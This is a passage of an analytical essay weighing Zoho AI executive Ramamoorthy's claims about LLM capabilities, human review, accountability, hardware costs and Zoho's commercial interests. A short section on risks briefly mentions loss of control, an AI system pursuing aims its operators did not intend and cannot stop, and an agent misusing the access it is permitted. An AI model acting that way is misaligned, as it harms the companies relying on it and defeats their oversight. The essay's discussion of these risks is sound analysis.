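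He has at times described LLMs as much more than summarisers. He told Arabian Reseller in early 2025 that older machine learning models work badly outside the data they learned from, whereas LLMs can adapt to situations that nobody trained them for. He said even models with 50 million parameters were beginning to show this. ARC-AGI-3 tests roughly this ability, so the 2026 scores support his claim that LLMs can adapt better than they support his view that reasoning will remain a human strength.

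His view is even harder to defend in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. A proof found with AI in November settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. These results make it difficult to say that people will remain better than AI at reasoning itself.

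They also undermine his advice about accuracy. He told Arabian Reseller that AI "often falls short" on problems that need 100 percent accuracy, but a mathematical proof needs to be completely accurate too. Mathematics suits AI because a failed proof does little harm if a person or program can check it and discard it. Business decisions can rarely be checked this way. A company may not learn for years whether it hired the right person or entered the right market.

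His argument about business context is stronger. However clever a model is, it can't deduce that a salesperson promised a customer a discount over lunch. A brilliant new recruit would have the same trouble on the first day. Each project in the Remote Labor Index comes with a brief and the necessary files, so an agent might do worse in a company whose records are scattered. But a recruit learns by looking things up and asking colleagues, and an agent can do some of this too if the company lets it. Missing context therefore slows adoption, but it doesn't permanently limit what models can do.

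Ramamoorthy's argument also rests on accountability. If an AI system wrongly refuses a loan or misreads a scan, the customer needs a person or a company to answer for it. He told SecurityBrief Australia that regulators in healthcare push for "more of the human". A more accurate model doesn't change the law, so this part of his argument would hold even if AGI arrived.

It doesn't follow that a person should make or approve each decision. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a model's wrong answers but also replaces one right answer in ten with a wrong one. If the model gets 80 answers out of 100 right, the reviewer fixes 10 and spoils 8, which raises the total to 82. If the model gets 95 right, the reviewer fixes 2.5 on average and spoils 9.5, which lowers the total from 95 to 88. With these invented rates, review stops helping once the model is right more than about 83 percent of the time,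 which is within the range of 80 to 90 percent that Ramamoorthy gave for LLMs in early 2025. Companies could still hold a manager responsible for the results, as they do for the work of human staff, without asking the manager to review every answer.

Good reviewers may also become scarce. Chatterjee (2026), in *Sridhar Vembu*, reports that Zoho's co-founder worries about AI's effect on human judgement and skills and on the jobs of junior professionals. People usually learn to judge work by doing it. If AI takes over the junior work, fewer people will develop the critical thinking that Ramamoorthy expects companies to rely on.

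He is still right about full autonomy, at least for now. Even Claude Fable 5.2 failed to match the professional on 58.7 percent of the freelance projects, and Anthropic's table lists two other strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at about 21 percent success. No sensible company would let such an agent work unchecked. But the best score was 2.5 percent only 13 months earlier, so he and his customers should expect to revisit this judgement often. His advice to try LLMs and see where they help has held up better than any fixed list of what they can't do.

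### The risks he discusses

Ramamoorthy mostly talks about the risks facing a company that handles other companies' data. He told Ghatak that Zoho was releasing prompt-based features in phases because it did not want the model to say something "inappropriate or inaccurate", and that it had built in guardrails against biased and racist output. Privacy comes up in almost every interview. The Federal also paraphrases him as recommending better digital literacy and stronger cybersecurity rules to deal with deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud. It quotes him as saying that "certain roles will become redundant" but that AI will create other jobs, as social media did.

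In his written interviews, Ramamoorthy doesn't discuss loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they can't reliably stop it. That may only be because trade journalists ask him about products. Chatterjee reports that Vembu, who has addressed catastrophic risk directly, considers the predictions overstated and a global pause in AI development unrealistic. Vembu and Ramamoorthy work for the same company, but that isn't enough reason to attribute Vembu's opinion to Ramamoorthy.

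Some of Zoho's privacy measures would also limit the harm from an agent that behaved badly, since an agent can't leak payroll data it can't open. But access rules don't determine what an agent does with the access it has. An agent authorised to issue refunds can keep issuing the wrong ones without exceeding its permissions.

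## How his caution fits Zoho's commercial position

Ramamoorthy's advice to use small models and ignore the hype suits the way Zoho sells AI. Zoho runs its own data centres, builds its own language models and includes most AI features in the ordinary subscription. Zoho benefits if customers share his opinions, so those opinions deserve more scrutiny than they would from someone with nothing to sell.

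### Owning instead of reselling

In early 2025 he told Arabian Reseller that many SaaS companies act as "glorified resellers of compute power and AI" and pass the cost on to customers. He seems to mean companies that rent servers from a cloud provider, pay a firm such as OpenAI to use its models, and add a margin. When a supplier raises its prices, such a company has to charge more or earn less. He said Zoho had invested in its own data centres more than a decade earlier and was building its own AI for the same reason. "We didn't rebrand ourselves as an AI company overnight," he added.

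The contrast with resellers is less sharp than he suggests. At the time, Zoho was running other developers' open-source models in its data centres because its own model was not ready. He also told Ghatak that Zoho quickly integrated ChatGPT for its customers after the "ChatGPT moment" of 2022.

Zoho spent roughly $20 million on AI computing infrastructure in the year to June 2025, including 256 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training a model. "We didn't just fine-tune an open model," Ramamoorthy told Business Today (2025), meaning that Zoho had trained Zia LLM from scratch. He told Arabian Reseller that one reason was to gain the know-how. Part of the return on the $20 million is therefore what his engineers learned, which would be valuable even if Zia LLM were no better than a free model.

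Zoho (2026) counts more than a million paying customers, most of them presumably companies with several users, so the $20 million comes to less than $20 per customer. That helps explain how Zoho could afford to bundle AI. The sum is also tiny by industry standards, since each trillion dollars the world spends on data centres is 50,000 times as much. Zoho has no outside investors and has never listed on a stock exchange, so it could hardly have spent on that scale even if it had wanted to.

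### Where Vembu agrees, and where he has moved

Zoho's co-founder, Sridhar Vembu, has expressed views much like Ramamoorthy's. According to Business Today's *'AI bubble might be deflating'* (2025), he wrote in February 2025 that corporate customers were in a "prove it to me" mode, "as they should be". Many of the uses he listed, such as fraud detection, were older than LLMs. He called autonomous AI agents "vastly overhyped" and compared them to self-driving cars, where engineers were making progress but the public should not get carried away. He was still enthusiastic about them, especially as help for programmers.

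At about the same time, Ramamoorthy was calling 2025 the year of agents and Zoho was launching Zia Agents. He and Vembu may not have disagreed, because Vembu was writing about agents that work on their own, while the agents in Ramamoorthy's examples look up a number and report it.

In June 2026 Vembu agreed with IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, that the multi-trillion-dollar boom in AI data centres was a bubble. Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu On Why Zoho Won't Chase AI Investment Bubble* (2026) reports that Zoho would instead invest in data curation, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. Vembu considers compilers the most important because he wants to use them to verify what AI produces. His complaint about hype extends to investment and share prices, while Ramamoorthy's is mostly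 about marketing and buyers' expectations.

In October 2026, Vembu warned that one person with AI could do the work of ten in any computer job. According to the news agency IANS, he wrote in the same post that industries that could never afford software engineers or digital marketers might now hire them. He did not conclude that nine in ten would be out of work, but he expected a painful rebalancing of the economy.

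He has greatly revised his opinion of what AI can do to office work while hardly changing his opinion of the boom. The two views are broadly compatible. Dot-com investors lost fortunes on a technology that later transformed business, so AI companies could be overpriced even if AI replaces much office work.

In his written interviews, Ramamoorthy goes no further than saying that some roles will become redundant. Zoho's own support figures are also far below Vembu's ten-to-one ratio. Its engineers went from closing 10 tickets a day to 12, and at Vembu's ratio they would close 100. Vembu was describing a risk across the economy rather than a result at Zoho, so he doesn't contradict the ticket figure. But a customer who planned around his warning would prepare for far bigger changes than one who planned around Ramamoorthy's advice.

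### Servers at four times the price

Rising hardware prices in 2026 tested the claim that owning infrastructure protects Zoho. In May Ramamoorthy said server and chip prices had nearly doubled in four months, and that this might explain some layoffs in the technology industry. By June he said the same server configuration cost "three to four times more" than six months earlier, according to Jaano Junction's *Zoho moves beyond software, launches its own servers*, which repeats an interview he gave to Moneycontrol.

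He exaggerated only a little, if at all. Deloitte reports that the price of memory for AI servers roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and is expected to rise fourfold over the full year. Free Press Journal, citing Tom's Hardware, reports that the average price of DDR5, a common type of memory, rose from $90 in August 2025 to $425 a year later.

Vembu also linked hardware prices to layoffs in May, as LatestLY's *Tech Layoffs Driven by Skyrocketing AI Infrastructure Costs, Not Just Efficiency* reports. A company on a fixed budget that pays more for servers has less left for salaries, even if AI does none of its employees' work. Zoho, a mild example, has avoided mass layoffs, but Vembu wrote in August that money for new employees was going to AI and data centres instead, according to Free Press Journal's *The Money That Would Have Gone To New Employees*. He said much of the increase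 in these costs was outside Zoho's control. His statements don't establish how many layoffs at other companies had the same cause.

Zoho's main answer to these costs is Nathu La, a server it announced in June 2026 after its engineers had spent more than five years designing it. Zoho says Nathu La uses 12 to 18 percent less power than comparable servers and costs 20 to 30 percent less over its lifetime. Zoho's *Why build a server from scratch?* (2026) argues that owning infrastructure lets the company keep its prices stable. But Nathu La runs on Intel processors, and Ramamoorthy acknowledged to Business Today that "the base chip is imported". Zoho had deployed only about 1,000 of the servers by then.

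A 30 percent saving from design is also small compared with a fourfold price rise. If a server's price rose from $10,000 to $40,000 and Zoho's design cut the new price by 20 to 30 percent, the server would still cost $28,000 to $32,000.

Owning servers does help in another way, because nobody can raise the price of a machine that a company has already bought. How much this helps depends on how fast the company's needs grow. With invented numbers:

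1. A company owns 1,000 servers and replaces 200 of them a year at $10,000 each, which costs $2 million.
2. The price rises to $40,000. The 200 replacements now cost $8 million, but the other 800 servers cost no more than before.
3. The company's customers start using much more AI, so it also needs 300 extra servers. It now buys 500 in the year and pays $20 million, ten times its old bill.

Zoho is closer to the third case. Its monthly API calls roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025, and Vembu said in October 2026 that AI use was still increasing rapidly. A company that rents all 1,000 servers may do worse in the end, since its provider can raise the rent on all of them, but it pays less up front.

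That October, Vembu reported that server prices had risen fourfold and that Zoho had cut its marketing budget. He apologised to employees for being unable to give them their "usual pay increase", and said that Zoho's headcount had not grown for 18 months, according to Prokerala's *Zoho freezes pay hikes as AI-driven costs rise dramatically*. Kanchwala, in *Zoho Skips 2026 Salary Hikes As AI Costs Surge*, describes the rise as cancelled, though Vembu's words could also mean a smaller one. Besides server prices, Vembu blamed an uncertain outlook for software and the geopolitical situation. Judging by the latest annual figure, falling sales in India are an unlikely cause. Zoho's revenue there grew 45 percent in 2025, according to Rediff's *Zoho Launches AI-Powered Zia Chat And Industry-Specific SaaS Solutions* (2026).

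Owning its servers seems to have protected Zoho's customers better than it protected Zoho. The company was still holding back price rises in August, and in October it told journalists in Beijing that it was not charging extra for AI. Zoho's employees bore part of the cost that a reseller would have passed on to customers. It is hard to say whether they would have been worse off if Zoho had rented its servers. Vembu complained in August about the price of AI tokens, which suggests that Zoho also buys some AI from outside, although he may have been talking about business in general.

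The same memory prices make right-sizing look wiser than it did in 2025. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes of memory just to hold them, and one with 100 billion needs 200. When memory costs four times as much, a company has a good reason to use the smaller model wherever it works, whatever it thinks about the future of AI.

### Model makers and Zia Chat

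Ramamoorthy also predicted in 2025 that the companies that make large models would move into business applications within a year, an uncomfortable forecast for Zoho. *从“懂回答”到“能执行”* (October 2026), from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, gives some evidence that they have. It reports a talk in which Xia Haifeng, chief operating officer of Zoho China, described users updating their Zoho sales records from inside workplace products named after Doubao and Qwen, the model families of ByteDance and Alibaba. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI tools to operate other software, and Zoho's version also works with Claude and ChatGPT.

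This supports his forecast if he meant that employees would do their work in the model makers' products. The support is weaker if he meant that model makers would sell their own sales databases and accounting programs, because in Xia's example the records stay in Zoho. Even the first outcome threatens Zoho, because an employee who does everything through another company's chat window hardly sees Zoho's software, and the employer may find that software easier to replace.

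Zoho announced its own chat window, Zia Chat, on 23 September 2026. It lets employees search company data, turn the data into reports and presentations, draft emails, assign tasks and hand longer jobs to Zia Agents, without opening each program. Vembu said at the launch that there was an "interface crisis" and that fragmented business context limits what AI understands about a company, which is very close to Ramamoorthy's argument about plumbing. Business Standard's *Zoho launches Zia Chat, enters vertical SaaS with seven industry apps* (2026) reports that customers can choose which AI model Zia Chat uses, and that early access would begin within a month, in English only. Zia Chat is too new for anyone to know whether employees will prefer it to ChatGPT.

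### Does Zoho's interest discredit him?

A sceptic could argue that Ramamoorthy's caution suits Zoho commercially. Zoho has a modest budget and launched Zia LLM with no model above 7 billion parameters, so buyers who decide that large models are unnecessary and AGI is a distraction are better prospects for the company. Enthusiasm for AI can also draw spending away from Zoho. Vembu wrote in August that larger companies were redirecting their technology budgets towards AI. Zoho's Raju Vegesna raised a similar worry in 2025, according to Info-Tech Research Group, saying that AI computing costs would reduce what companies spend on SaaS.

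His advice about connecting systems serves Zoho even better than his doubts about large models do, because Zoho sells more than 55 programs that already share data, and buying more of them is the easiest way to follow the advice. Forrester warns that when one vendor's platform controls identity, data access and extensions for everything, that platform becomes the main point of risk. However, Ramamoorthy told Ghatak that companies needn't replace all their software at once.

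A commercial interest in a claim doesn't make it false. It isn't clear that his opinions follow from Zoho's strategy, since he directs its AI research and his opinions may have partly shaped that strategy. His team had concluded by about 2023 that businesses needed narrowly focused models, two years before Zoho had a language model of its own to sell.

A second reply is that Zoho lets customers use outside models. A company that relied on distrust of those models would be unlikely to do this. But openness may also serve Zoho's interests. Vembu said at the Zia Chat launch that the goal was to "commoditise intelligence". If AI models become cheap and interchangeable, customers have more money left for the software that holds their data, which Zoho sells. This does weaken the sceptic's case, because Zoho can profit from excellent large models as long as they are cheap.

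Ramamoorthy says more than 85 percent of customers prefer Zoho's bundled AI to connecting an outside model. This preference is weak evidence of quality, since the bundled AI usually costs nothing extra and an outside model may need a separate account and bill.

Zoho's plan for models of up to 100 billion parameters would be a stronger reply if the company had produced one. In July 2025 it said that the first increase in size would come by the end of that year, according to Entrepreneur India's *Zoho Bets Big on AI with Proprietary Large Language Model, Agents*. In June 2026 it was still developing the 32-billion and 100-billion models, and press reports of the Zia Chat launch in September mention no larger Zoho model. Leiphone reports that a Zoho vice-president, Mathivanan, said in October that the company preferred small and medium-sized models of its own and would not match its competitors'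 spending. Constellation Research's *Zoho makes big AI move with launch of Zia LLM* quotes the analyst Holger Mueller as saying that Zoho now had to show it could keep up with the competition, which it has not yet done, at least on model size.

Zoho's commercial interest matters most for claims only Zoho can check, such as the 85 percent figure or Ramamoorthy's estimate that small models can handle 80 percent of business uses. It matters much less for his argument about plumbing, which any company can test by giving an AI system access to one disconnected process and seeing how far it gets. His concession that larger models reason better is easier to believe because it goes against Zoho's interest.
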